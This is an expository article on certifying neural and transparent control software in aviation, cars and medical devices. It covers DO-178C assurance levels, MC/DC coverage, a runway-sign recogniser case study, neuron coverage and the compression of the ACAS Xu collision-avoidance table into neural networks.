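# Certifying control software in aircraft, cars and medical devices: neural networks and readable alternatives

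## What an approval authority asks to see in control software

Control software controls a machine's physical actions, such as how hard a car brakes, how far an aircraft's control surfaces move or how much insulin a pump delivers. Because a mistake can kill, developers in aviation, road vehicles and medicine have to convince people outside the development team that the software is fit for use. Engineers call this process certification or approval. Most of the evidence is a linked set of written requirements, design documents, reviewed code and tests, and only a small part comes from running the machine and seeing it work.

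Industry designed that trail for programs that engineers write by hand, and it suits neural controllers poorly. A neural controller is a trained neural network whose output directly selects or sets a control action, and its behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers that no engineer chose. One proposed alternative is a generated transparent controller, a program, tree or formula that an automated process produces and a person can read. The process can be a language model, a search, or distillation, which fits a simpler model to a network's answers. Whether readability would help with approval depends on the approval rules.

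In *Classification for Avionics Capabilities Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Schweiger, Annighoefer and colleagues reduce the burden of proof for avionics to intent, correctness and innocuity. The developer must show that the software carries out its intended function completely and correctly, and that it contains no harmful unintended function. Innocuity is hard to test for because tests written from requirements find missing behaviour, but no requirement prompts anyone to test for extra behaviour.

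### Four standards and their legal standing

IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, which deals with dangers from malfunctioning electronics and software. ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles, and IEC 62304 covers the life cycle of medical software. Civil aviation has had its own series of documents since 1982. RTCA, a US standards body, published the current one, DO-178C, in December 2011. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same content under the name ED-12C.

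None of the four is a law. The US Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) presents DO-178C as an acceptable way to show compliance with the agency's regulations, though not the only one. An applicant who chooses it must follow it in all applicable respects. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) takes the same position, and adds that any alternative must give an equivalent level of software safety and win the agency's approval for each product. Few applicants propose an alternative. *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (Bello, Geißler and colleagues, 2024) describes DO-178C as the primary document that the American, European and Canadian authorities use for software.

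Software standards are less binding for cars and medical devices than for aircraft. ISO 26262 is voluntary in most markets, but carmakers write it into contracts with their suppliers. The US Food and Drug Administration recognises IEC 62304 as a standard that manufacturers may cite in their submissions.

### Assurance levels

All four standards require more rigorous work when a failure could do more harm. An assurance level is the degree of rigour required. In avionics, the level determines which objectives apply. An objective is a statement the developer must show to be true, such as "low-level requirements comply with high-level requirements". *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) gives the number of objectives at levels A to D. The last column of the table draws on *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a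 NASA study for the FAA that reconstructed the argument implicit in DO-178C level by level.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Main additions over the level below |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | The strictest coverage measure; checks on machine code that the compiler adds |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Decision coverage; many checks by someone other than the author |
| C | Major | 62 | Low-level requirements; source-code checks; statement coverage |
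| D | Minor | 26 | High-level requirements; tests of the finished program |
| E | None | 0 | |

Requirements increase most from Level D to Level C, where the detailed design and source code are first examined. Levels A and B differ by only two objectives.

Cars use Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASIL) A to D, which engineers derive from how severe the possible injury is, how often the dangerous situation arises and how well a driver could control it. ASIL D is the strictest, unlike in avionics, where level A is. Medical software falls into class A if it cannot injure anyone, B if it can cause a non-serious injury and C if it can cause death or serious injury.

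### One rule from requirement to test

An invented rule for a drone's collision avoidance shows what the paper trail looks like.

| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| System requirement | The drone shall avoid aircraft that threaten to collide with it. |
| High-level requirement | When avoidance is enabled, the software shall command a climb if an intruder is less than 25 seconds or less than 2,000 feet away. |
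| Low-level requirement | Call `climb()` when `enabled` is true and either `time_s` is below 25 or `range_ft` is below 2000; otherwise do not call it. |
| Code | `if enabled and (time_s < 25 or range_ft < 2000): climb()` |
| Test | Enabled, 20 seconds, 5,000 feet. Expected result: climb. |

Requirement traceability means that a reviewer can follow this chain in both directions. The reviewer starts from a system requirement and confirms that some code implements it and some test checks it. The reviewer also starts from a line of code and looks for the requirement that justifies it. Suppose a programmer had added `and altitude_ft > 500` to keep the drone from manoeuvring close to the ground. The condition may be sensible, but no requirement justifies it, so the developer must delete it or write a requirement for it. DO-178C obliges the developer to send such "derived" requirements to the people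 who assess the safety of the whole system, who can then ask what happens when two drones meet at 400 feet.

*Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (Zrelli, Misson and colleagues, 2025) describes a real example of this exercise at level B. The team wrote 16 high-level requirements for a drone, linked each to its parent in a traceability matrix and modelled them in Alloy, a tool that searches for situations in which a set of requirements fails. Alloy found a situation in which the system identified a threat but did not manoeuvre. One requirement did not specify when a manoeuvre should begin, and another did not set priorities among several threats. The team rewrote both before writing any code. An independent reviewer then reviewed the requirements using a checklist.

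After the repair, Alloy found no further counterexample, but it had searched only situations with up to five objects of each kind, and its output read "Assertion may be valid". Formal verification in the full sense is mathematical proof that a system satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated range. For the invented rule, the property might be that an enabled system always climbs when the intruder is nearer than 2,000 feet, whatever the time to closest approach. A proof tool tries to construct an input that breaks the property. If it can establish that no such input exists, the property holds for the whole range, whereas a test checks only one input. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, is for developers who want to use such proofs as evidence.

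### Structural coverage and MC/DC

Once the requirement-based tests exist, the developer measures structural coverage, which is how much of the code's structure those tests exercise. DO-178C uses three measures. Statement coverage, required from level C upward, means that the tests run every statement. Decision coverage, required from level B upward, means that every decision comes out both true and false during the tests. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests show that each condition within a decision can independently change the outcome.

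The climb rule has the form "if A and (B or C)", where A stands for enabled, B for under 25 seconds and C for under 2,000 feet. Four tests achieve MC/DC:

| Test | A | B | C | Climb? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | true | true | false | yes |
| FTF | false | true | false | no |
| TFF | true | false | false | no |
| TFT | true | false | true | yes |

TTF and FTF differ only in A and give different outcomes, so that pair isolates A. In the same way, TTF and TFF isolate B, and TFF and TFT isolate C.

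The weaker measures miss more errors. TTF alone runs every statement, and adding FTF gives decision coverage. Both tests would still pass if the programmer had typed only `if enabled`, but TFF would expose that mistake. MC/DC can miss errors too. If the programmer had written "either B or C but not both", all four tests would pass, and only a fifth with all three conditions true would reveal the error.

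Engineers accept the gap because the number of tests needed to cover every combination of inputs grows too fast. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, explain that a decision with n inputs needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC in general, against 2ⁿ for every combination. They reproduce a count of logical expressions in five level A avionics units from 1995. About four in five expressions had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. With 36 inputs, MC/DC needs about 37 tests, while testing every combination would take about 69 billion, or nearly 22 years at a hundred tests a second.

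Coverage analysis checks both the tests and the requirements behind them. If the tests never run a line of code, the developer may not simply write a new test based on the code, since that would only confirm that the code does what it does. The developer has to find out why no test based on the requirements ran the line. Perhaps a test or a requirement is missing, or the line has no purpose and should be removed, or it serves another configuration and the developer can show that it stays inactive in this one. Hayhurst and colleagues quote the official reasoning that code without a requirement could produce an unintended function, and that coverage analysis is a feasible way to find it.

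### Networks and tables as software

As software, a neural network is a short piece of generic arithmetic and a long list of numbers. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) describes it as layers of nodes joined by edges, with a weight on each edge and a bias on each node. Each layer takes the values x from the layer before and computes f(Wx + b), where W holds the weights, b holds the biases, and f is a simple fixed function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Training sets W and b from examples. Two layers of 50 nodes already have 2,500 weights between them. The code that computes the layers is a few loops, and it is the same for a network that flies a drone as for one that doses insulin.

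A lookup table is built the same way. It stores a grid of situations with a score or an action for each, and at run time the program finds the nearest grid points and reads off the answer instead of computing it. A table covering five measurements at 20 values each has 3.2 million entries. Each entry is the answer for one situation, so a person can look it up, judge it and correct it without disturbing the rest, whereas a single weight in a neural network is not the answer to anything, and changing it can shift the output across the whole range of inputs.

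In both cases, structural coverage is much weaker evidence of thorough testing. A handful of tests will run every loop and take every branch, so the developer can report full MC/DC after checking almost none of the behaviour.

A neural network's weights might fit DO-178C's category of "parameter data item", which is data that influences the software's behaviour without changing its executable code and that the developer manages separately. *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012), a guide to the revision, lists this category among the new topics. The developer must show that the file is correct and complete, and at level B someone independent must confirm it. This check is laborious but meaningful for a table of values. It is unclear what "correct" would mean for a file of weights, since no requirement specifies what value any particular weight should have.

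### Do the rules demand readable logic?

None of the four standards explicitly sets interpretability as a criterion. According to Pothon, the DO-178C committee was under a directive to keep the objectives independent of technology. ISO 26262 comes closest, listing readability and comprehensibility among the properties for the design of software units. In avionics, the demand for interpretability comes indirectly, through objectives with other names.

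From level C upward, the developer must show that the source code complies with the low-level requirements, which a reviewer can hardly confirm without understanding both. Reviewers also need to follow the algorithms to confirm that they are accurate, especially near discontinuities, where a small change in input flips the output. High-level requirements must be verifiable at level C and low-level ones at level B, so it must be possible to devise a check with a definite pass or fail. For traceability, the developer must give a reason for each piece of code, and must also explain any untested code. Neural networks have trouble meeting these objectives. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) met some of them at level C, but only by treating the trained networks themselves as the low-level requirements.

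Other objectives don't depend on how the program works inside. It must satisfy its high-level requirements, withstand abnormal inputs and run properly on the target computer, and testers can establish all of this from outside. Version control and archiving work equally well on an opaque file. Level D requires little else, and the FAA circular doesn't count source code as part of the approved design at that level. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) accordingly found that a machine-learning component could satisfy the level D objectives.

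Even at the higher levels, review by a human reader is customary but not strictly required. Holloway and Graydon point out that only the objectives in DO-178C are binding. The activities it describes for meeting them, including reviews, are suggestions, and an applicant may propose others if the authority agrees. Schweiger and colleagues think authorities could already certify a frozen network, one that no longer learns, if verifiable requirements exist and testing can reach the required coverage, and they do not require that anyone understand the network.

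An applicant who offers a substitute for reading must argue that it serves the same purpose, and that purpose is often unwritten. Pothon reports that a companion document, DO-248C, now gives a rationale for each objective. But Holloway and Graydon searched both DO-248C and the standard it accompanies, and in many cases found no reason why a given set of objectives should be sufficient. Committee members had agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary but disagreed, sometimes intensely, about why. Structural coverage is one of the objectives with a stated purpose, which makes it easier to see that full coverage of a network's loops doesn't serve it. For most of the others, whether a substitute is accepted depends heavily on the individual assessor.

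Readable code that passes may also be unsafe. Compliance with DO-178C establishes that software meets its requirements. Holloway and Graydon stress that this shows the software is safe only if a separate process has assigned the right level and supplied requirements that cover every hazard. If the invented rule should have said 40 seconds instead of 25, every link in its chain would still hold and all four tests would still pass.

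## A runway-sign recogniser taken through the avionics standard

Pilots use the signs beside an airport's runways and taxiways to know where they are and where they must stop. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, trained a neural network to find these signs in camera images and compared its development with each level D objective of DO-178C. *Runway Sign Classifier* extends the work to level C. The network is a perception component, not a controller. It detects signs, and a pilot or other software steers and brakes the aircraft. The case is still useful because the two papers document which objectives a network can meet and how the developers dealt with the rest.

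The team imagined three uses for the same network, which could be acceptable for one use and not for another because the required level differs. As a pilot's aid, it would trigger a spoken readout of each sign. Level D is enough for this use because the pilot can see the sign too, so a mistake would matter little. As a safety monitor, it would warn the crew about a "do not enter" sign and brake the aircraft if nobody reacted, which requires level C. On an aircraft that taxis by itself, its output would feed directly into steering decisions, which would require level B or A depending on the type of aircraft.

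### Level D: evidence from outside the network

The network is a version of YOLOv2, a widely used object detector. It takes a 128 by 128 pixel image and returns a box around each sign, labelled as a mandatory instruction (red background) or information (yellow background). Its written requirements look much like those for any other component. For example, it must process an image within 100 milliseconds and find more than 95% of the signs.

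The developers took 500 labelled images from the FlightGear flight simulator, covering four airports in varied weather and at different times of day. They trained the network on 55% of the images, used 15% to tune it and kept 30% for testing. They also labelled about 50 real frames from cockpit videos on YouTube. A detection counted as correct if the label was right and the box overlapped the true one by more than half. The first test results fell short, and the developers found that some conditions had too few training images and some reference boxes were in the wrong place. After they fixed both, the network scored above 99% on the simulated and real images together.

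That score was measured on about 200 ordinary test images. Even a perfect result on 200 independent images would leave an error rate of 1.5% plausible, which would meet a 95% requirement but not a much stricter one.

For level D, the team treated the written requirements and the training images together as the high-level requirements, and colleagues reviewed both. The team sorted the test images into folders named after the requirements, so that a reviewer could see that each requirement had a test. It also tested the network on images of abnormal conditions, such as poor light and objects that carry text but are not signs. People can gather all of this evidence without knowing how the network reaches its answers.

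The weights still had to fit somewhere in the certification documents. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* proposes treating the trained network as the low-level requirements, from which engineers write or generate the code. The idea comes from DO-331, a supplement to DO-178C for teams that design software as an executable model. The approach is convenient at level D, which doesn't require teams to verify or trace low-level requirements or measure structural coverage, and so omits the objectives that a network can't meet.

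The same paper also rejects the other obvious category, the parameter data item, because the developer would then have to verify all the behaviour that results from the weights, which it considers impossible for a large network. This verification objective applies at level D, unlike the objectives for low-level requirements. Whether a network can pass at level D therefore depends partly on how the developer classifies its weights.

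Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a network can meet every necessary level D objective, but they did not carry out all of the work. They tested on a PC and did not load the program onto an aircraft computer, reasoning that this step is no different for a network than for other software. The project had no connection to a real aircraft programme, so no authority had to rule on the argument.

### Level C: a second network in place of the missing evidence

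At level C, the low-level requirements must pass review. *Runway Sign Classifier* discusses 23 objectives that apply at this level but not at level D, including three from DO-331. It leaves out planning, version control and source code, which the authors regard as ordinary work. The table lists selected objectives from both levels.

| Objective | Level D | Level C | Evidence for the sign network |
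|---|---|---|---|
| High-level requirements are accurate and consistent | Yes | Yes | Review of the text and images |
| The program satisfies the high-level requirements | Yes | Yes | Tests on labelled images |
| Low-level requirements comply with high-level requirements | No | Yes | Tests of the trained network |
| Safety assessors receive any derived low-level requirements | No | Yes | Second network and monitor |
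| Low-level requirements trace to high-level requirements | No | Yes | Second network and monitor |
| Tests cover the low-level requirements | No | Yes | Second network and monitor |
| Tests run every statement | No | Yes | Second network and monitor |

In the third row, tests can replace reading because DO-331 lets developers run a model to show that it complies with the requirements above it. But they must also show that the test cases, procedures and results are correct.

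No amount of testing helps with the next three rows. To report a derived requirement, someone has to notice behaviour that no requirement specified, and nobody can find it by reading the network's weights. Tracing fails for the same reason, and so does any claim that the tests cover everything the network "requires". Statement coverage is easy to achieve, but the authors did not rely on it because it would show so little.

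For these objectives, the team changed the system around the network by adding a second network and a safety monitor that compares the two networks' outputs.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, which detects signs in a single stage | Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions and then classifies them |
| Layers in the image-processing part | 19 | 50 |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |
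| Source of training images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |

Different people built the two networks, and the requirements also call for different hardware and separate test teams. The monitor passes on the first network's output only if both networks give the sign the same label and their boxes overlap enough. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid. The authors argue that this arrangement lets the whole system keep level C while each network needs only level D, because a mistake by one network normally results in an output marked invalid rather than a false reading.

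The monitor measures overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. The team set the limit at 0.32, which is lenient. If one of two identical boxes moves sideways by half its width, the overlap is one third, and the monitor still accepts the pair. The team chose this limit to keep the system available (giving an output) more than 95% of the time, so it doesn't reflect how often the system may be wrong.

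Redundancy helps only to the extent that the networks make different mistakes. Using different designs, tools and images makes shared mistakes less likely, but the paper does not report how often both networks make the same mistake. Both sets of images must also meet the same list of data requirements, so a condition missing from the list may be missing from both sets.

That list is the core of the team's data management. It covers three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day and three ranges each for distance, camera height and sideways offset. The developers tagged every image with the requirements it meets, then used a tool to turn the tags into a traceability matrix and a chart of how many images support each requirement. They stored the two image collections separately to prevent leakage between them.

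This applies requirement traceability to data and gives a reviewer something concrete to check. But the list allows 1,296 combinations of conditions, more than twice the number of images in the original simulator set, so each condition can have plenty of images while many combinations have none. The distance ranges also run only from 10 to 16 metres, although the system requirement carried over from the first study covers any sign less than 75 metres away. Dmitriev and colleagues chose the numbers in their system requirements arbitrarily, so the mismatch does no harm in a prototype. On a real project, however, every image could trace to a data requirement while most of the required distances went untested.

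By the paper's count, the team met 14 of the 23 objectives directly, covered four by testing the model instead of the final program and justified five through the architecture. But in the paper's entries for individual objectives, only the last four rows of the first table rely on the architecture. The remaining objective concerns how parts of the code exchange data and control. The team expects conventional analysis to satisfy it but did not perform that analysis.

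### What stands in the way of levels B and A

Dmitriev and colleagues left the self-taxiing version for future work. The obstacles they name apply at level C and above: nobody can verify the network as a set of low-level requirements, and structural coverage reveals little about it. They were still evaluating four possible remedies: redundant networks, coverage measures designed for networks, large numbers of simulated taxiing scenarios, and a check during operation that compares the activity inside the network with the range seen in normal tests.

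Redundancy worked at level C because it lowered the requirement for each network to level D, where the awkward objectives do not apply. If redundancy again lowered the requirement by one level, the networks in a level B system would need to meet level C, which includes those objectives. In later work, the group also raised low integrity and variable performance as concerns in calculating the risk of a system that contains a network (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024, *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*).

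*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a study sponsored by the FAA, builds its case for a hypothetical level A system on intent, correctness and innocuity instead of the DO-178C objectives. After touchdown, three networks, each with its own camera, estimate how far the aircraft is from the runway's centreline and which way it is pointing. Innocuity was hard to show because engineers cannot always identify the parts of a network and trace them to requirements. Paul and colleagues therefore ask the developer to list the ways the network could fail and to handle each one with a requirement on the network or a rule in the software that receives its output. One such rule announces a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row, but it would miss an error that all three networks shared. Paul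 and colleagues also concede that it is hard to prove such a list complete, and their argument is a template whose premises still need evidence.

### Covering the code and covering the neurons

Tests can achieve full structural coverage of a neural network without detecting a bad weight. For example, a hypothetical single-node network labels a sign using the amounts of red and yellow in its background, each measured from 0 to 1. It computes `score = w1*red + w2*yellow` and labels the sign "mandatory" if the score is above zero. The weights should be 1 and −1, but training produced 1 and −0.2.

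| Red | Yellow | Score | Answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.88 | mandatory | yes |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.08 | information | yes |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.14 | mandatory | no |

The first two tests run every statement and exercise both outcomes of the only decision. Since that decision has a single condition, they also achieve MC/DC. Both tests pass, and the bad weight goes unnoticed until the recogniser encounters a dirty yellow sign. A large network has the same problem with millions of weights.

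*DeepXplore* (2017) compared code coverage with neuron activation in real networks. Ten randomly chosen inputs ran every line of code in all the networks tested, but activated no more than 34% of the neurons in any of them. In three networks that classify photographs, the share was 1.5% or less. The paper proposed neuron coverage as a better measure, which is the percentage of neurons that at least one test activates by pushing their output above a set threshold.

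Neuron coverage can also be too easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that two images achieved 100% coverage on LeNet-1, a small network that reads handwritten digits, because most inputs activate nearly all of its neurons. Researchers have proposed stricter measures. One divides each neuron's range of outputs into sections and requires the tests to reach every section. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) adapts the idea behind MC/DC to pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers, so two layers of 50 neurons each give 2,500 pairs to cover.

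A stricter measure is worth the effort only if tests that score higher on it find more faults. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared seven measures across six combinations of model and dataset and five sizes of test set, 210 configurations in all, and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey, cites earlier experiments that found no strong correlation between coverage and the number of misclassified inputs.

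*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) proposed an alternative without thresholds, which measures how widely the outputs in each layer vary and how they vary together. It reported that this measure tracks the ability of tests to reveal faults. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that it doesn't behave like a coverage measure. Suppose two tests drive a neuron to +10 and −10. The variance is 100. Two more tests that produce +5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5, although the larger test set checks everything the smaller one did. The 2021 paper's remedy was to ignore any test that lowers the score, but then the order of the tests matters. The same four tests give 100 if the extreme values come first and 62.5 if they come last. In experiments, Kim and colleagues saw the score fall by up to 10.42% depending on the order.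 The measure also has no maximum, so developers can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

Even a well-behaved measure of neuron coverage would not do the job of structural coverage in DO-178C, where developers look for the requirement behind any line of code that the tests leave unused. When tests leave a neuron inactive, the developer cannot tell which requirement it was meant to serve, and removing it may change the network's answers on other inputs. Dmitriev and colleagues listed neuron coverage as a possible remedy but noted that someone would first have to work out what it means at each assurance level. A year later, *Runway Sign Classifier* found no relevant measure for its networks.

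### Proving that the aircraft runs the same network

The sign team covered four level C objectives on the model alone, but those objectives concern the program that would run on the aircraft. To produce that program, engineers export the network from the training software to an exchange format, generate C code from it and compile the code for a different processor. Each step can alter the arithmetic. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for instance, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A network adds up thousands of products, and the code generator or compiler may put these additions in a different order from the training software.

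In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, a 2025 study from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, Valot, Fabre and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail at which a description can specify a network's arithmetic.

| Level | What the description fixes |
|---|---|
| 0 | The mathematical formulas |
| 1 | The number formats, and what happens when a value is too large for them |
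| 2 | The order of every operation, and the approximations for functions such as the exponential |
| 3 | The hardware that performs each operation and the way it rounds |

At level 3, the aircraft program and the training software give identical results down to the last bit. Valot and colleagues consider this very costly, and it would tie the developer to one version of the training software, which changes regularly. Developers could instead repeat every check on the aircraft computer. As a compromise, the paper proposes an error budget, for use with the guidance that aviation bodies are drafting for learned components.

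The budget is simplest for the largest error. Let f be the true value, f₁ the trained model's answer and f₂ the answer from the aircraft program. Then

|f − f₂| ≤ |f − f₁| + |f₁ − f₂|.

If the designer allows an error of 1.0 and the trained model's largest error is 0.55, the implementation may add about 0.44 without exceeding the allowed error. The paper derives similar margins for other measures of accuracy, and the smallest margin becomes the limit for the implementation. The engineer checking the aircraft program then needs only this limit and a set of the trained model's answers, not the true values.

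The method was tried on two helicopter networks, one that estimates the aircraft's weight and one that estimates the loads on it. The weight estimator's tightest margin was on R², the share of the variation in the true values that the model explains. The designer required at least 0.83 and the trained model reached 0.841, so the aircraft program's output could differ from the model's by no more than 0.008 on any sample. The table gives the largest difference over 4,288 samples.

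| Number format | Largest difference | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on an embedded processor | 0.0000007 | yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | yes |
| bfloat16, a 16-bit format with fewer significant digits | 0.02 | no |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | yes |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | yes |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02 | no |
| 10-bit integers | 0.03 | no |

Only the results in the first row come from the kind of processor an aircraft might carry; the others come from a server. At 32 bits, the difference was more than 10,000 times smaller than the limit. Rounding is therefore manageable for these networks if the developer doesn't compress the numbers too far.

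The tools caused more trouble. The code generators didn't support the type of layer in the weight estimator, so the team rebuilt that network by hand in Scade, a modelling tool that produces C code. They also had to adjust the exported files before any generator would accept them. The exchange format, ONNX, does not fully specify what happens when a number overflows. Unless the conversion tools are qualified or have a long enough record in service, someone has to compare the network before and after each conversion.

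The differences in the table are also measurements on a finite set of samples, so an untested input could exceed the limit. Valot and colleagues suggest that future work might prove that the limit holds or estimate the probability of exceeding it. A tiny numerical difference can matter more in a network that chooses between labels, because it can change the chosen label when two scores are nearly equal. Valot and colleagues extend their formulas to labels and to boxes like those of the sign recogniser by calculating how much accuracy would be lost if every score or corner shifted by the full margin in the worst direction. However, both of their experiments used networks that output a single number.

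## ACAS Xu: why a collision-avoidance table was compressed into a network

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It chooses a turn by comparing scores stored in a large table, which researchers have trained neural networks to replace. Unlike the runway-sign recogniser, these networks are neural controllers, because their output selects the manoeuvre. They also have an exact specification, which the recogniser lacked. For every encounter in the table, a developer can look up the answer the network should give.

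ACAS Xu belongs to the ACAS X family, the planned successor to TCAS II, which large airliners have carried for decades. Maggard's FAA presentation *Collision Avoidance Systems* (2023) describes a move from rules and heuristics to optimised logic. ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, advises pilots to climb or descend. ACAS Xu can also advise turns, and the networks imitate that part of its logic.

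### From a model of encounters to a table of scores

The designers of ACAS X do not write rules about when to turn. They write a model of how encounters unfold and a list of penalties, and a computer works out the best advisory for each situation. The model is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (where the aircraft are and how they are moving), a set of actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward or penalty for each step. The score of taking action a in state s is

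Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′).

R is the immediate reward, P is the probability that the next state is s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, so each score is calculated as if the system will always choose the best action afterwards. Dynamic programming computes the scores backwards from the states in which the encounter ends.

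Suppose a near mid-air collision scores −1,000 and a turn advisory scores −1 (all numbers here are invented). In a "close" state, the risk of a near mid-air collision is 2% without a turn and 0.1% with one, so giving no advisory scores −20 and advising a turn scores −2. One step earlier, in a "distant" state, giving no advisory leads to the close state 30% of the time and to safety otherwise. Because the system can still advise a turn in the close state, waiting scores 0.3 × −2 = −0.6. Advising a turn now would score −1 even if it removed all risk, so the system waits. The penalties and probabilities determine when the system advises a turn, without an engineer choosing a distance.

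In 2016, Julian, Lopez and colleagues, in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, described the table for turns. Seven inputs define a state:

| Input | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ρ | Distance to the other aircraft (the intruder) |
| θ | Direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading |
| ψ | Heading of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading |
| v_own | The aircraft's own speed |
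| v_int | The intruder's speed |
| τ | Time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation |
| a_prev | The previous advisory |

The first five describe the encounter as seen from above, and τ adds the vertical dimension. The system uses the previous advisory to avoid switching advisories without good reason. The five possible advisories are clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left or right at 3 degrees per second.

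In flight, the program finds the grid point nearest to the measured state and reads five scores. Because sensors are imperfect, it does this for several plausible states and weights each by its probability. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the intruder is far away and a 40% chance that it is close. If it is far away, silence scores −1 and weak left scores −2. If it is close, they score −30 and −3. Silence is the better choice in the more likely state, but its weighted score is −12.6, against −2.4 for weak left, so the system advises the turn. A table holding only the best advisory for each state would lack the scores needed for this calculation. The system also combines scores when there are several intruders at once.

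### Why two gigabytes was too much

Seven inputs with just 14 values each would give 105 million combinations. According to Julian and colleagues, dynamic programming produced hundreds of gigabytes of scores. The designers cut this 180-fold by dropping grid points where the scores change smoothly. The remaining 120 million states have five scores each, which makes 600 million numbers, or about 2.4 gigabytes at four bytes each.

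Modern computers can easily hold that much, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, as Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) explain in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. They wanted the logic to run on computers already in service, and estimated that anything under 120 MB would be small enough. Memory is still scarce in avionics. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that the latest versions of one flight management computer have 512 MB. The networks began as a way to avoid certifying new hardware, but they made the software much harder to certify.

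### Folding the table or training a network

The 2016 paper compared two compression methods. The first, "origami", splits the table into 25 sub-tables, one for each pair of previous and new advisory, and looks for sub-tables that are nearly the same. Many differ mainly by an offset. Suppose that, for one geometry, one sub-table has scores of −15, −12 and −10 at three values of τ, and another has −35, −32 and −30. Subtracting the lowest score from each row turns both into 0, 3 and 5, so the program can store that row once, along with the two offsets. It also compares sub-tables with each other's mirror images, since turning left in one encounter is equivalent to turning right in its reflection. Two sub-tables can share a copy if they differ by no more than a set tolerance.

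At the strictest tolerance, 15 distinct sub-tables remained, taking up 812.6 MB, and the best advisory stayed the same in 99.66% of states. Even when all 25 sub-tables shared a single copy, the table took up 172.7 MB, so none of the reported versions would have met the later 120 MB target.

The second method trains a neural network to reproduce the scores. The network passes the seven inputs through six hidden layers and returns five scores. Its 600,000 parameters occupy 2.4 MB, a thousandth of the table's size.

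Mean squared error, the usual measure of error in training, depends only on the size of each mistake, so a network can have a small error and still choose the wrong advisory. If the true scores are −10.0 for weak left and −10.5 for clear of conflict, a network that returns −10.4 and −10.2 is only slightly off, but the aircraft no longer turns because clear of conflict now has the higher score. Julian and colleagues therefore used an asymmetric loss, which raises the penalty when the network scores the best advisory too low or any other advisory too high. The extra factor is four times as large for the best advisory, to balance the four others. With this loss, the network preserved 90–94% of the table's turn advisories, compared with 72–74% with mean squared error.

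The network changed the best advisory in 2.07% of all states. The rate was 6–10% among states where the table advises a turn, and these states matter most for avoiding a collision.

The 2018 paper also tested decision trees, which are usually considered readable. A tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the intruder is closer than some distance, and ends at a stored set of scores. Trees of up to 100 MB gave a different advisory than the table did in more than 6% of states. They would also have been hard to read. At 40 bytes per node, for example, a 100 MB tree has 2.5 million nodes.

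### What the simulations measured

Julian and colleagues then simulated 1.5 million encounters with each version, weighting each by how likely it is in real airspace. They counted near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which aircraft lose vertical separation and pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally. They also counted alerts and changes in the direction of the system's advice (reversals).

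| Version | Size (MB) | Best advisory changed | NMACs per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | about 2,400 | – | 1.546 | 55.5% | 0.74% |
| Origami, 15 sub-tables | 812.6 | 0.34% | 1.545 | 55.5% | 0.74% |
| Origami, 8 sub-tables | 492.6 | 0.36% | 1.545 | 55.6% | 0.77% |
| Origami, 7 sub-tables | 446.9 | 5.98% | 1.296 | 65.3% | 0.68% |
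| Origami, 1 sub-table | 172.7 | 11.61% | 1.554 | 62.6% | 1.18% |
| Network | 2.4 | 2.07% | 1.272 | 53.1% | 0.69% |

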